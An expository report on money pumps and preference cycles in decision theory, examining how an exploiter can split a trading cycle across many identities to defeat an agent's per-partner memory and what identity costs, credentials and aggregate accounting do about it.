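# Splitting a money pump across many trading identities

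## Preference cycles, money pumps and what an agent can remember

In decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, a money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it had a reason to accept each one. The agent prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up, but ends up having paid for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers have used money pumps since the 1950s, mostly to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The pattern they have discussed most is the preference cycle, in which an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

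An agent caught in a money pump can notice that it keeps losing money to the same trader and stop dealing with him. But a trader who expects this can offer each swap under a different name, so that the agent buys only one thing from each name, and it wanted that thing. Whether the agent can still protect itself depends on what it remembers.

### One lap of the pump

Suppose an agent owns a good A and $10. It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and it will pay $1 to swap a good for one it prefers. An exploiter who has a B and a C offers it three swaps.

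| Swap | The agent gives | The agent gets | What it then owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A and $10 |
| First | A and $1 | B | B and $9 |
| Second | B and $1 | C | C and $8 |
| Third | C and $1 | A | A and $7 |

Each swap is a leg, and a full round of swaps is a lap. The agent's holding is the goods and money it owns at a given moment. One lap takes the agent from A and $10 to A and $7, while the exploiter gets B and C back and is $3 richer. The agent's preferences haven't changed, so the exploiter can repeat the lap. After three laps the agent has A and $1. On the tenth leg it pays its last dollar and is left with only B.

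Someone who watched only the second trade would see an ordinary purchase, in which an agent pays a dollar for a good it prefers. They could detect the loss only by comparing what the agent held at the start of the cycle with what it held at the end.

The pump works only if each preference in the circle holds by a margin larger than the fee. If the agent preferred B to A, but not by enough to give up a dollar for it, it would refuse the first trade. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, states this condition over pairs of a good and a sum of money. With the numbers above, the agent must prefer B with $9 to A with $10, C with $8 to B with $9, and A with $7 to C with $8. It must also prefer A with $10 to A with $7, as anyone who prefers more money would. These four preferences form a circle among holdings, not just among goods. The last one makes the outcome a loss by the agent's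 own standards, since, as Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, giving money away is not irrational if you don't care about having it.

For the pump to run for several cycles, the agent must still be willing to pay for each trade at every level of wealth it reaches. An agent with only two dollars left may value them more than trading A for B, and then the pump stops early.

An agent might claim to prefer B and still refuse, on principle, to pay for it. Gustafsson rules this out by requiring that if you strictly prefer one thing to another, you still prefer it when it comes with some small cost. On this view, every strict preference has some margin. If a dollar is too much, an exploiter can ask for ten cents, and a lap then costs the agent thirty cents. This is a smaller loss, but the agent has still paid for a good it already had.

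The requirement is hard to meet when the margin is smaller than the smallest coin. Gustafsson's remedy is to charge the agent a chance of paying instead of a certain fee. An agent that would refuse to hand over a cent might accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of losing one. The exploiter then collects only occasionally, but he risks nothing. In the version that Gustafsson treats as standard, only the last of the three swaps carries a fee, so at a dollar's fee a full cycle would cost the agent $1 instead of $3.

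### How preferences come to run in a circle

An agent can have cyclic preferences without being very confused. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down, unless she can taste the difference, in which case she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

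Let A be the cup with three lumps of sugar, B the cup with two and C the cup with one. She prefers B to A, because the two taste alike and B has less sugar, and she prefers C to B for the same reason. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers A because it is sweeter. Each preference is sensible, but together they form a cycle.

She compares the cups first by taste and then, if taste does not settle the matter, by sugar content. Rabinowicz shows that combining two criteria this way can always produce a cycle when the first ignores differences below a threshold, since small differences add up. Here, two differences that are each too small for her to taste add up to one that she can taste.

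A café owner with the other two cups could now run the pump. The drinker starts with three lumps and pays a few cents for the cup with two, which tastes the same and is better for her. She pays a few cents more for the cup with one. That cup is noticeably less sweet than the one she started with, so she pays again to get three lumps back. The fees would have to be small, because her wish to save one lump is probably weak. Under the margin condition, a weak preference limits what an exploiter can charge for that trade, but the preferences still form a cycle.

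The first published money pump was about academic jobs. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) imagined a Mr. S. who can become an assistant professor at $6,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or a full professor at $5,000. He prefers each rank to the one below it, despite the $500 cut in pay, but he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor because it pays $1,000 more. If A is the assistant professorship, B the associate professorship and C the full professorship, his preferences are the same as those of the agent above.

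In the story told by Davidson and colleagues, a cynical department head charges Mr. S. $25 to exchange the assistant professorship for the associate one, and another $25 to exchange that for the full professorship. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head remembers that Mr. S. prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so a third exchange is possible. The story ends before the third payment. A footnote credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with inspiring it. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a later work, published in 1965 by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. In his own retelling, a dean with three contracts collects $20 three times, hands back the original contract and gets ready to start again.

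It is not entirely clear what the 1955 story was meant to prove. Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with choice from the whole set of jobs. They held that choosing rationally means choosing an option to which you prefer no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they also meant to show that Mr. S. ends up paying for what he could have kept for free. But later writers took that second point from the story, and it is the one that matters for avoiding financial losses.

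Davidson and colleagues cautioned that Mr. S.'s choices are evidence that his preferences are cyclic, but that we would reconsider if we learned he had changed his mind about the first and third jobs along the way. Someone who sees only one round of trades cannot tell a fixed cycle from a change of taste, and Mr. S. loses the fees in either case.

### Judging each trade alone, and seeing the whole series

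An agent that accepts all three legs judges each trade as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent with foresight reasons backwards from the end. Suppose it knows that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the series. At the third leg, with C and $8, it would accept and finish with A and $7. Accepting the second leg therefore means ending with A and $7, while refusing means keeping B and $9. If it prefers B and $9, as seems natural, it will refuse the second leg. Knowing this, it accepts the first leg and stops there, having paid $1 for a good it prefers to A. If it instead prefers A and $7, it refuses the first offer and again avoids being pumped. Rabinowicz once argued that foresight is therefore a sufficient defence, but he later found that an exploiter who repeats every refused offer can pump such an agent too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in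 *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, sought a version that rests on weaker assumptions about how far the agent trusts its own future choices.

Foresight of this kind requires a forecast of future offers. In the philosophical debate, the agent is assumed to have one. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more does not necessarily show irrationality. An agent in an ordinary market does not know which offers will come. When a stranger offers it B in exchange for A and a dollar, it has no particular reason to expect that a second stranger will offer C and a third will offer A. It cannot reason backwards from an end it does not know about, but it can look at what has already happened.

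### Two things an agent could remember

The usual money pump argument ignores the agent's past. In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted to an online forum, a reader of Gustafsson's book objects to this. The writer prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions on a pizza, and sees no danger in these preferences because an agent who notices a pump can refuse the trade. The writer blames separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available to the agent, not on those it has already lost. According to the writer, this amounts to assuming that agents have no memory.

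An agent could remember every trade it made and still obey separability, provided it gave no weight to the options it had lost. The principle restricts what may count as a reason for a choice, not what the agent may remember. We can therefore settle what an agent would have to remember to notice a money pump without settling whether it may rationally act on what it remembers.

One reply to the post argues that there is little point in bringing in memory. It accepts that a suitable memory lets the agent escape the pump, but says this does not settle whether we should describe the agent as having a preference ordering over outcomes. This is a fair point about the theory of preference, but it does not help an agent that has cyclic preferences now and wants to keep its $10.

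"Memory" is too coarse a word for that agent's purposes, because it could keep two quite different records.

The agent could keep a per-partner record, which lists separately for each name what it gave, what it got and what it paid. People ordinarily guard against cheats this way, as when they stop going to a garage that overcharged them.

Or the agent could remember what it has held. This record lists its goods and money over time and needs no names. After one lap, the record is A and $10, then B and $9, then C and $8, then A and $7.

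If the exploiter uses only one name, the agent can detect the money pump from either its record of trades under that name or its list of past holdings. The trade record shows that the agent gave up A, later got it back, and paid $3 in between. The list of holdings shows A twice, the second time with $3 less. An agent that checks either record before agreeing to a second cycle has enough information to refuse and limit its loss to $3.

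But a per-partner record tracks identities, the names or accounts under which people trade, and one person may control many of them. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many identities to defeat a system that treats each as a separate party. The department head could have done the same to Mr. S. by using a different accomplice for each of the two later exchanges. Suppose the offers of B, C and A come from three different names, and the agent has never dealt with any of them before. Which of the two records lets it stop the pump?

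## How splitting the cycle defeats memory of trading partners

Only the list of past holdings protects the agent when the cycle is split across trading identities. If three strangers make the three offers, the agent has no record of any of them, so its memory of trading partners can't reveal the loss. This was easy to overlook when the exploiter in the story was always one department head.

### What Schick's agent remembers

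The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) that a person with cyclic preferences can stop the pump by noticing what is going on. After paying for two new arrangements, he can look back at them, see where a third would leave him, and turn it down. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," Schick wrote, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes.

This defence relies on Schick's view that an agent does not have to value its trades independently. The pump works on an agent that prices each swap by itself, so that a B is worth a dollar more than an A whatever the agent bought yesterday. Rabinowicz cites Schick for the similar point that someone may think each bet in a set is fair and still turn down the whole set, because he can calculate that together the bets lose money. Likewise, an agent may be willing to pay $1 for each of the three swaps but unwilling to pay $3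 for all of them, since together they amount to giving up A and $3 to get A.

The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists the assumptions behind the money pump argument, one of which is that past trades must not influence what the agent now prefers to trade for. Without this assumption, the $2 the agent has already spent can count against the third swap.

The agent has to remember spending the $2 in order to count it. Readers of Schick disagree about what his agent is doing. Rabinowicz treats the defence as foresight. In Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Mr. S. catches on after two exchanges and refuses any further transactions with the department head. This defence relies on remembering a partner. Levy also quotes the philosopher David Lewis on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis thought there were few "sneaky Dutchmen" around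 to offer them, and "if ever you see one coming, you can refuse to do business with him." This point wasn't central to his argument, because he thought the victim's real fault was holding contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. Levy likewise calls the threat easy to defuse.

Avoiding a money pump is easy only if you can recognize the person running it. If the department head sends accomplices to make the later trades, Mr. S. can refuse to deal with him again and still lose the second and third $25 to people he has never met.

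If he remembers his contracts instead, he knows that he started as an assistant professor and has paid $50 to become a full professor. Whoever then offers him the assistant professorship for another $25, he can see that he would be paying a total of $75 for the job he started with. New names therefore defeat Schick's defence only if the agent remembers his partners but not his trades.

A pump that relies on hidden identities still takes the agent's money, but it is little evidence of whether cyclic preferences are rational, because it doesn't meet Gustafsson's condition that the agent know the whole set-up in advance.

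### What a per-partner policy can see

Call a policy per-partner if the agent's reply to an offer depends on only two things, the offer and the agent's past dealings with the identity that makes it:

reply = *f*(offer, past dealings with this identity)

The offer states what the agent would give and what it would get. The agent's list of past dealings with a stranger is empty. Its reply doesn't depend on its dealings with other identities or on what it currently holds, except that it can't give away what it doesn't have.

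Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, modelled a similar problem in file sharing, where users download files from one another but would rather not serve files themselves. Each player applies a decision function to another player's past actions to decide whether to help that player. If the history is private, it includes only the other player's actions toward the player who is deciding. A stranger policy applies to players with no history.

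If an agent with a per-partner policy accepts each of the three legs when a stranger offers it, an exploiter with enough unused names can repeat the cycle for as long as the agent can pay. The proof and the counts of names below are original to this report.

The exploiter uses a new name to offer the agent B in exchange for A and $1. The agent has never dealt with that name, so it accepts, as it would from any stranger. He then offers C for B and $1 under a second new name, and A for C and $1 under a third. The agent accepts both for the same reason. It now has A again and $3 less.

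After the first lap, the agent's records contain three new names. But its policy uses only the record of whoever is making the current offer, and the exploiter's next name has no record. The second lap therefore goes exactly as the first did, and so does every later one. The exploiter can run *m* laps with 3*m* names.

This holds no matter how well the agent handles partners it knows, because the exploiter never uses a name twice. Keeping a perfect transcript of every conversation, or refusing for life to deal with anyone who once overcharged the agent, would not help.

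The agent could accept each offer from a stranger only with probability *p*. The exploiter then repeats a refused offer under a new name, much as Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter repeated his offers to an agent with foresight. On average he needs 1/*p* names for each leg of the cycle. If *p* is 1/2, a lap takes an average of six names instead of three, and the agent also refuses about half the offers it gets from honest strangers.

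An agent with inconsistent preferences is not necessarily exploitable. *On money pumps* (2001) presents a formal framework in which behaviour that satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps. But an agent that accepts every leg of the cycle from new partners can't get that protection by keeping a separate record of its trades with each one.

### Refusing strangers

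If the agent keeps a per-partner policy, it can stop the pump only by refusing some leg of the cycle to every stranger, including honest ones. If it never swaps C for A with someone new, an exploiter using fresh names can still move it from A to B and from B to C, collecting $2, but cannot complete the cycle.

An honest shopkeeper with an A to sell can't trade either, and neither can an agent that has owned a C from the beginning, would prefer an A, and has never lost money to anyone. The agent can limit what it loses by giving up the trade in the cycle that it cares about least. With strangers, it then acts as though it lacked the preference behind that trade, so its remaining preferences don't form a cycle.

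Feldman and colleagues describe the same difficulty. A user caught taking files without giving any can return under a new identity, which they call whitewashing, and other users can't tell him from a real newcomer. Helping all strangers encourages whitewashing, but refusing them all discourages newcomers.

Both policies were tested in simulations where providing a file lowered the server's score by 1 and raised the client's by 7, so the best possible average score was 6 per round. Players who always helped strangers failed completely to establish cooperation against players who never helped anyone and changed identity after every transaction. Refusing all strangers also failed when histories were private, because two willing players would refuse each other at their first meeting and neither could build up the record of help that the other required.

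Private histories worked less well in a larger group, even when players kept their names. The average score settled at 3.7 in one run with 60 players but fell to 0.5 in another with 120, as players met the same partner less often. A record of a partner is useful only if the two players meet again, and in a large enough group they may not.

A policy called "Stranger Adaptive" did best overall in these simulations. A player using it helps a stranger with a probability equal to the services that strangers have recently provided divided by the services they have consumed. What one stranger does therefore affects how the player treats the next, so the policy is no longer per-partner.

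Giving all strangers one combined score still wouldn't stop a money pump. In file sharing, a stranger who takes a file and gives nothing back does the harm in that one transaction, so it shows up in the combined score. In the pump, each stranger delivers exactly what the agent asked for, at a price it was willing to pay. If the agent pooled its opinions of those strangers, it would conclude that strangers are excellent trading partners. To stop the pump, it has to pool the goods and money from all of those trades instead.

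Refusing to make one of the trades with strangers may not protect the agent. Suppose the agent will swap C for A with anyone it has dealt with before. The exploiter sells it B under the name Smith and C under the name Jones, then returns as Smith to offer A. The agent has dealt with Smith before, so it accepts. The exploiter has completed the cycle with two names and can reuse them for the next one. To be safe, the agent must also refuse that trade with any past partner whose good record the exploiter could have built himself.

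Feldman and colleagues use the word "traitor" for a player who builds a good record and then exploits it. In a simulation of 2,000 rounds in which players shared their records and never cleared them, cooperation thrived until one cooperator turned traitor after 600 rounds. Others saw how well she was doing and copied her, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Giving weight only to recent behaviour solved the problem in the simulation, because a traitor's recent behaviour is bad. It doesn't help against Smith, whose recent behaviour consists of selling the agent something it wanted.

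### How many names the exploiter needs

An agent that keeps trading with strangers can still force the exploiter to use more identities. The number he needs depends on how strictly the agent treats each partner. The counts below assume that he offers only the three trades in the cycle and that the agent accepts each one unless its rule forbids it.

Suppose first that an agent keeps a net account for each name, recording the goods gained and lost and the money paid. It refuses any swap that would leave the account showing money lost and no good gained. Every swap brings in one good and gives up another, so this happens only when all the goods in the account cancel out.

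With a single name, the exploiter gets through two legs and the agent refuses the third. With two names, he can go on for ever. Smith takes the agent from A to B and from C to A, and Jones takes it from B to C. After two laps, the agent's accounts look like this:

| Account | A | B | C | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0 | +2 | −2 | −$4 |
| Jones | 0 | −2 | +2 | −$2 |

The agent has gained two Bs from Smith and two Cs from Jones, so neither account breaks the rule. Another lap adds one more B to Smith's account and one more C to Jones's. The goods never cancel out within either account, so the agent never refuses.

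A careful agent might notice that it has given Smith two Cs and $4 for two Bs, although it prefers C to B. It could then tighten its rule and refuse any swap that would leave it with a net exchange with that partner that it would have rejected as a single offer. The exploiter can respond by adding a third name, Brown, and having each name repeat one trade. Smith always sells B for A, Jones always sells C for B, and Brown always sells A for C. With each name, the agent now only ever buys a good it prefers to the one it gives up, so three names are enough however long the pump runs.

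Suppose instead that the agent keeps the original net-account rule and also refuses to repeat a swap under the same name. The exploiter can then use a name at most once for each of the three legs, and can't use it for all three because the goods would cancel out on the last one. Each name therefore covers at most two legs. Since *m* laps contain 3*m* legs, the exploiter needs at least 3*m*/2 names, rounded up.

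The exploiter can take the agent through two laps with exactly three names, without any name repeating a swap, by changing names after every two legs. Smith takes the agent from A to B and from B to C. Jones takes it from C to A and then, in the next lap, from A to B. Brown takes it from B to C and from C to A.

The strictest rule is to trade only once with each partner. The exploiter then needs a new name for every leg, or 3*m* names for *m* laps. By the earlier proof, no per-partner policy that always accepts the three legs from strangers can force him to use more. But under this rule the agent can never return to a baker whose bread it liked.

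| Laps | Agent's loss | Names needed: net-account rule | Names needed: net-account rule and no repeated swaps | Names needed: one trade per partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | $6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | $9 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | $30 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| *m* | $3*m* | 2 | 3*m*/2, rounded up | 3*m* |

The exploiter needs two, five or nine names to take $9 from the agent, depending on the agent's rule. If the agent refuses repeated swaps as well as cancelled accounts, he can earn at most $2 from each name, so he needs five. If it trades only once per partner, he can earn $1 from each name, so he needs nine. Whether that deters him depends on what a name costs.

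Refusing repeated swaps gives less protection when the cycle is longer. Rabinowicz constructs a cycle of a hundred alternatives for an agent that judges by a hundred criteria and prefers whichever of two alternatives does better on most of them. At a dollar a swap, one identity could collect $99 from this agent before the goods they had exchanged cancelled out. Ten trips around the cycle would take only eleven identities, compared with a thousand if the agent traded only once with each.

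The net-account rule also has a loophole if the exploiter can offer something besides the three legs. He could add a free pencil to Smith's first swap. Smith's account would then always show a pencil gained, so the agent would never refuse him, and the exploiter could run the whole pump under that one name. To close the loophole, the agent would have to decide how much a pencil is worth.

### Adding the accounts

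Smith's account shows two Bs gained and two Cs lost, and Jones's shows the reverse. The goods cancel out when the two accounts are added together, leaving −$4 and −$2, for a total of −$6. The agent began with A and $10 and now has A and $4.

This isn't a coincidence of the example. Each trade changes the agent's holding by certain goods and a certain amount of money, and the agent enters each trade in exactly one account. It can add up the trades in the order they happened, or add up each partner's trades first and then combine the totals. The result is the same. If nothing but trading changes what the agent owns, then

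sum of all per-partner accounts = present holding − starting holding

where the agent keeps a separate total for each kind of good and for money.

Clearing houses, where banks settle what they owe one another, do similar calculations. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Glossary* (2003), their procedures often include calculating each participant's bilateral or multilateral net position. A bilateral position covers a participant's dealings with one other participant, like the agent's account with Smith. *Multilateral net settlement position*, an entry in ACT Wiki, an online reference work for treasurers, defines the multilateral position as all the transfers a participant has received minus all those it has made to the others. A bank can't work out its overall position from one bilateral figure, even an accurate one.

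The agent can do the addition in time to save itself a dollar. Suppose three strangers approach it, and it has already bought B from one and C from another. Before replying to the stranger who offers A, it adds the proposed swap to the two it has made:

| Partner | A | B | C | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of B | −1 | +1 | 0 | −$1 |
| Seller of C | 0 | −1 | +1 | −$1 |
| Seller of A, if the agent accepts | +1 | 0 | −1 | −$1 |
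| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$3 |

Each row above the total is a purchase the agent wants to make, but together they amount to paying $3 for nothing. If the agent bases its reply to the seller of A on that total, it refuses and keeps C and $8. This is no longer a per-partner policy, because the reply depends on what the agent bought from the other two sellers. Whether it is rational to refuse a preferred good because of money already spent is a separate question.

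The exploiter can't change the total in the bottom row by using more names. If he spread two laps over six identities instead of two, the agent would have more accounts to add, each with smaller entries, but the total would still be −$6. The agent doesn't need to find out which names belong to the same person, because its per-partner records already contain every swap and every dollar. It only has to add them up.

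## What fresh identities cost, and whether checking identity would help

An agent that never adds up its accounts might still escape the pump if the exploiter ran short of identities. That could happen if each identity cost him more than it earned, or if someone made sure that every identity in the market belonged to a different person.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two identities belong to different computers. Many networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. If one machine poses as all of them, the copies give no protection.

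In his model, entities broadcast messages to one another. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty entities may present several and do anything else their computing resources allow. Every message arrives, and nobody can jam the network. An identity can be an unforgeable code derived from a cryptographic key. Others can use the key to confirm that the Smith who writes today is the Smith who wrote yesterday, but not that Smith and Jones are different people.

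Without a trusted authority, an entity must either test new identities itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for them. The only direct test is a task that one entity could not do alone, such as storing a large amount of random data under each name or solving several puzzles within a time limit. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so a computer with ten times the resources can pass as ten identities. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, one entity can use the same computer to pass under any number of names, one after another.

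Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs ten entities to vouch for it, ten faulty entities can vouch for any number of invented identities, and fewer than ten can do so with enough combined computing power. Even a single weak attacker can get in several times if honest entities run their tests at different times. With a hundred honest entities, the attacker can present a different name to each of ten groups of ten, and gain ten identities when each group vouches for the name it tested.

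Separate identities are therefore safe without an authority only if all entities have nearly the same resources, all of them test all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the system. Douceur's claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgment about real networks, but he proves what an attacker gains when a condition fails. The alternative is an authority that certifies identities, and a system may rely on one implicitly. Some networks, for example, identified machines by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that hands out addresses.

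The timing problem matters most for a money pump because the exploiter needs his names one after another. A market that sets each new trader a puzzle makes him spend computing time on each name but doesn't limit how many he can have. Douceur notes that a storage test can continue indefinitely, with the tester repeatedly asking for pieces of the stored data. That would catch someone who has to keep all his names active, but an exploiter who has finished with a name can let it lapse.

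### Who pays when names are cheap

If anyone can escape a bad reputation by registering again, other people have a reason to distrust newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss this distrust causes. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fixed fraction of players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record behind every name, but a player who has just changed names looks like a newcomer.

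When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the last round. This fails if new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with him again. One drastic remedy is for all players to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistyped key would also end all cooperation.

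A sturdier remedy is for newcomers to pay dues. They cooperate with established players, who cheat them often enough that nobody wants to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. If a fraction α of players leaves each round, the best average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

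compared with 1 when names are permanent. With a tenth of the players leaving each round, this comes to about 0.95. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player loses about half a point, mostly to dues paid on arrival. The people who pay include genuine newcomers who have done nothing wrong. On the auction site eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear while sending goods to established buyers at once.

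An entry fee charges newcomers openly, but it shuts out those who can least afford it. In one example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, and players again stay for ten rounds on average. A fee high enough to stop a wealthy player from cheating once and paying to come back would be worth more than 100 points to a poor player, who can expect to gain at most 10 points in those rounds.

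Dues and fees on new names are meant to deter people who cheat and then switch names to escape their records. The money pump's exploiter has no bad record to escape, so these charges can stop him only by making the pump unprofitable.

### The exploiter's sum

Suppose a name costs *k* and the exploiter can use it for *t* legs of the cycle, collecting a fee *f* each time. Splitting the cycle pays only when

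*tf* > *k*

The stricter the agent's rule for dealing with each partner, the fewer swaps the exploiter can make under one identity. Over two laps at $1 a swap, the exploiter collects $6 and makes three, two or one swaps under each identity, depending on the rule.

| Agent's rule | Legs per name | Profit if a name costs $0.50 | Profit if a name costs $1.50 | Profit if a name costs $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
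| Net account for each partner | 3 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Net account and no repeated swaps | 2 | $4.50 | $1.50 | −$1.50 |
| One trade per partner | 1 | $3.00 | −$3.00 | −$9.00 |

Under the first rule, the exploiter can keep using the same two names, so he eventually recovers their price, however high, if the agent has enough money. Under the other two rules, each name eventually stops working, so a high enough price per name stops him.

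How high the price of a new name must be depends on how much the agent is willing to pay for each trade. A price of $1.50 per name would protect the coffee drinker, who pays only a few cents for each cup she prefers, but not Mr. S., who pays $25 for each exchange. Even if he dealt only once with each partner, the exploiter would make a profit of $23.50 on every name. A charge that is the same for everyone therefore gives the least protection to the agents with the strongest cyclic preferences, who have the most to lose.

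A registration fee also deters an exploiter less if he has several victims. Suppose he registers the name Smith with a marketplace for $50, and every agent there trades only once with each partner. He earns only $1 from the first agent, but if a hundred agents have the same preferences, he earns $100 by selling one B to each. No agent's record shows what Smith sold to the others.

Once a name earns more than it costs, the exploiter has no reason to stop at a few. Goel and Plaut (2020), in *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing*, found the same all-or-nothing pattern in markets where prices rise faster than the quantity bought, as water tariffs often do. A customer in such a market can save money by splitting her purchases between false accounts. In one version of their model, each extra account is worth *v*(1 − ρ) to her before the cost of creating it, where *v* is the value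 of what one account buys and ρ, which is at most 1, is higher when prices are closer to proportional to quantity. If *v* is $10 and ρ is 0.8, the account is worth $2. She creates no false accounts if they cost $2 or more, and wants an unlimited number if they cost less. Goel and Plaut assume that every account costs the same, but acknowledge that the second false one may be easier to create than the first.

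In other games a player wants several names but not an unlimited number. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, describe players who share a reward of 10 according to how many names each has entered, at a cost of 0.1 per name. Against three other names, a player gets 2.4 by entering one name and 3.8 by entering two. Each new name takes part of its share from the player's earlier names, so each adds less than the one before, and with these figures she does best with fourteen. The exploiter's names don't compete with each other in this way, because each takes a dollar from the agent until the agent has none left.

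The exploiter's gain doesn't shrink as the market grows, either. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, considers an exchange that sets prices from the preferences traders report, and derives a cost per identity that is enough to deter false ones. That cost falls towards zero as the market grows, because each extra identity has less influence on prices. A money pump earns a dollar per leg without needing to influence prices, so an identity charge that protects a large exchange could be far too low to protect an agent trading there.

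### Charging strangers a deposit

The agent could make new names more expensive by charging strangers a fee before dealing with them. Suppose it keeps net accounts, refuses repeated swaps, and charges each new name a nonrefundable $3. The exploiter gets two legs out of a name, so he would pay $3 to earn $2. A dealer who expects to sell the agent ten different things over the years, making $1 on each, would still come out $7 ahead. But a dealer with only a single B to sell would lose money, so the agent would lose his business too.

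The charge works because the honest dealer expects to make more trades than the exploiter can. If the agent traded only once with each partner, both would earn one fee, so no charge could deter the exploiter without also deterring the dealer. A charge of 40 cents would then reduce the agent's loss to $1.80 a lap, and a charge of $1 would amount to paying nothing for a B. But each agent collects its own charge, so an exploiter with a hundred victims would have to pay it a hundred times.

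A refundable deposit would deter the exploiter less. Friedman and Resnick mention a bond that a trader forfeits if a central authority decides he has behaved unacceptably. But Smith and Jones each delivered what they promised, so the authority would have no reason to keep either bond, and the exploiter would lose only the use of his money while the bonds were held. The authority would have to add up all of the agent's purchases to see the loss, and an agent that did this itself would not need the bond.

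### Moving goods between names

Transferring goods between names is another expense for the exploiter. Suppose he uses each name for only one trade. Under the first name, he gives the agent a B and receives an A. He has to offer an A under the third name, so he transfers the A from the first name to the third. Before the next lap, he transfers the B he received under the second name to a fourth, and the C he received under the third to a fifth. If he starts with one B and one C, *m* laps require 3*m* − 2 transfers.

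Anyone who can see who owns each good, such as a marketplace that keeps a public ledger, can use these transfers to link the names. The agent usually can't see the transfers, but if the goods have serial numbers, it may notice that the A on offer is the one it gave away two trades ago. In Gustafsson's retelling of the story about Mr. S., the dean hands back the original contract, which would be an obvious clue if it came from a supposed stranger.

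The exploiter can buy more stock to avoid leaving this trace. If he owns a spare A from the start, he can run one lap without any transfers. For each further lap he needs another A, B and C. He gets an equal number of goods back, so his main cost is having money tied up in them. A transfer also wouldn't prove that two names belong to one person, because honest dealers routinely buy stock from each other.

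### What an identity credential certifies

A market could instead ask an authority to ensure that each person has only one name. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to do this without revealing who anyone is. A trader writes her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The authority checks that she has not asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the authority's signature onto the letter, which she can then show to other traders. Cryptography can do the same with electronic messages. Friedman and Resnick call the result a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, valid for one community, such as a market.

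More recent systems put similar ideas into practice. According to *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), World ID gives each human one credential after a biometric check, and Privacy Pass issues anonymous credentials with a quota for each user. World ID's credential is a proof of personhood, meaning evidence that a different human stands behind each account. Both systems' guarantees fail if people can resell or share the credentials, or if automated agents can generate them. If people rent out their credentials, the rent becomes the exploiter's *k*.

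AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, are harder to tell apart than people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to them, because an agent has no body to scan and its owner can copy its abilities at almost no cost. It suggests fingerprinting the agent's underlying model or requiring its operator to vouch for it or put up collateral, but says that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that someone could use swarms of cloned agents to evade reputation systems. It proposes a scheme that keeps agents distinct from the humans responsible for them, and claims to prove that the scheme resists Sybil attacks under stated assumptions about cryptography and the systems involved.

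In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, asks what an agent's identity should consist of and, among other things, whether identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. The choice would matter to an agent that remembers its partners, because if sellers had a new identity for each task, it could not recognise even an honest one. But as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes it, the draft is about software that can access an organisation's systems, which is a different problem from finding out whether two sellers are the same person. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk due in November, mentions over 600 formal responses to the draft.

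The proposal most relevant to split trades is to link every agent to its principal, the person responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per human principal, and would let other agents see when several agents share one. A reputation system could then disregard many endorsements of a seller if they all came from one principal.

An agent could use the same information to keep its records by principal:

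reply = *f*(offer, past dealings with this principal)

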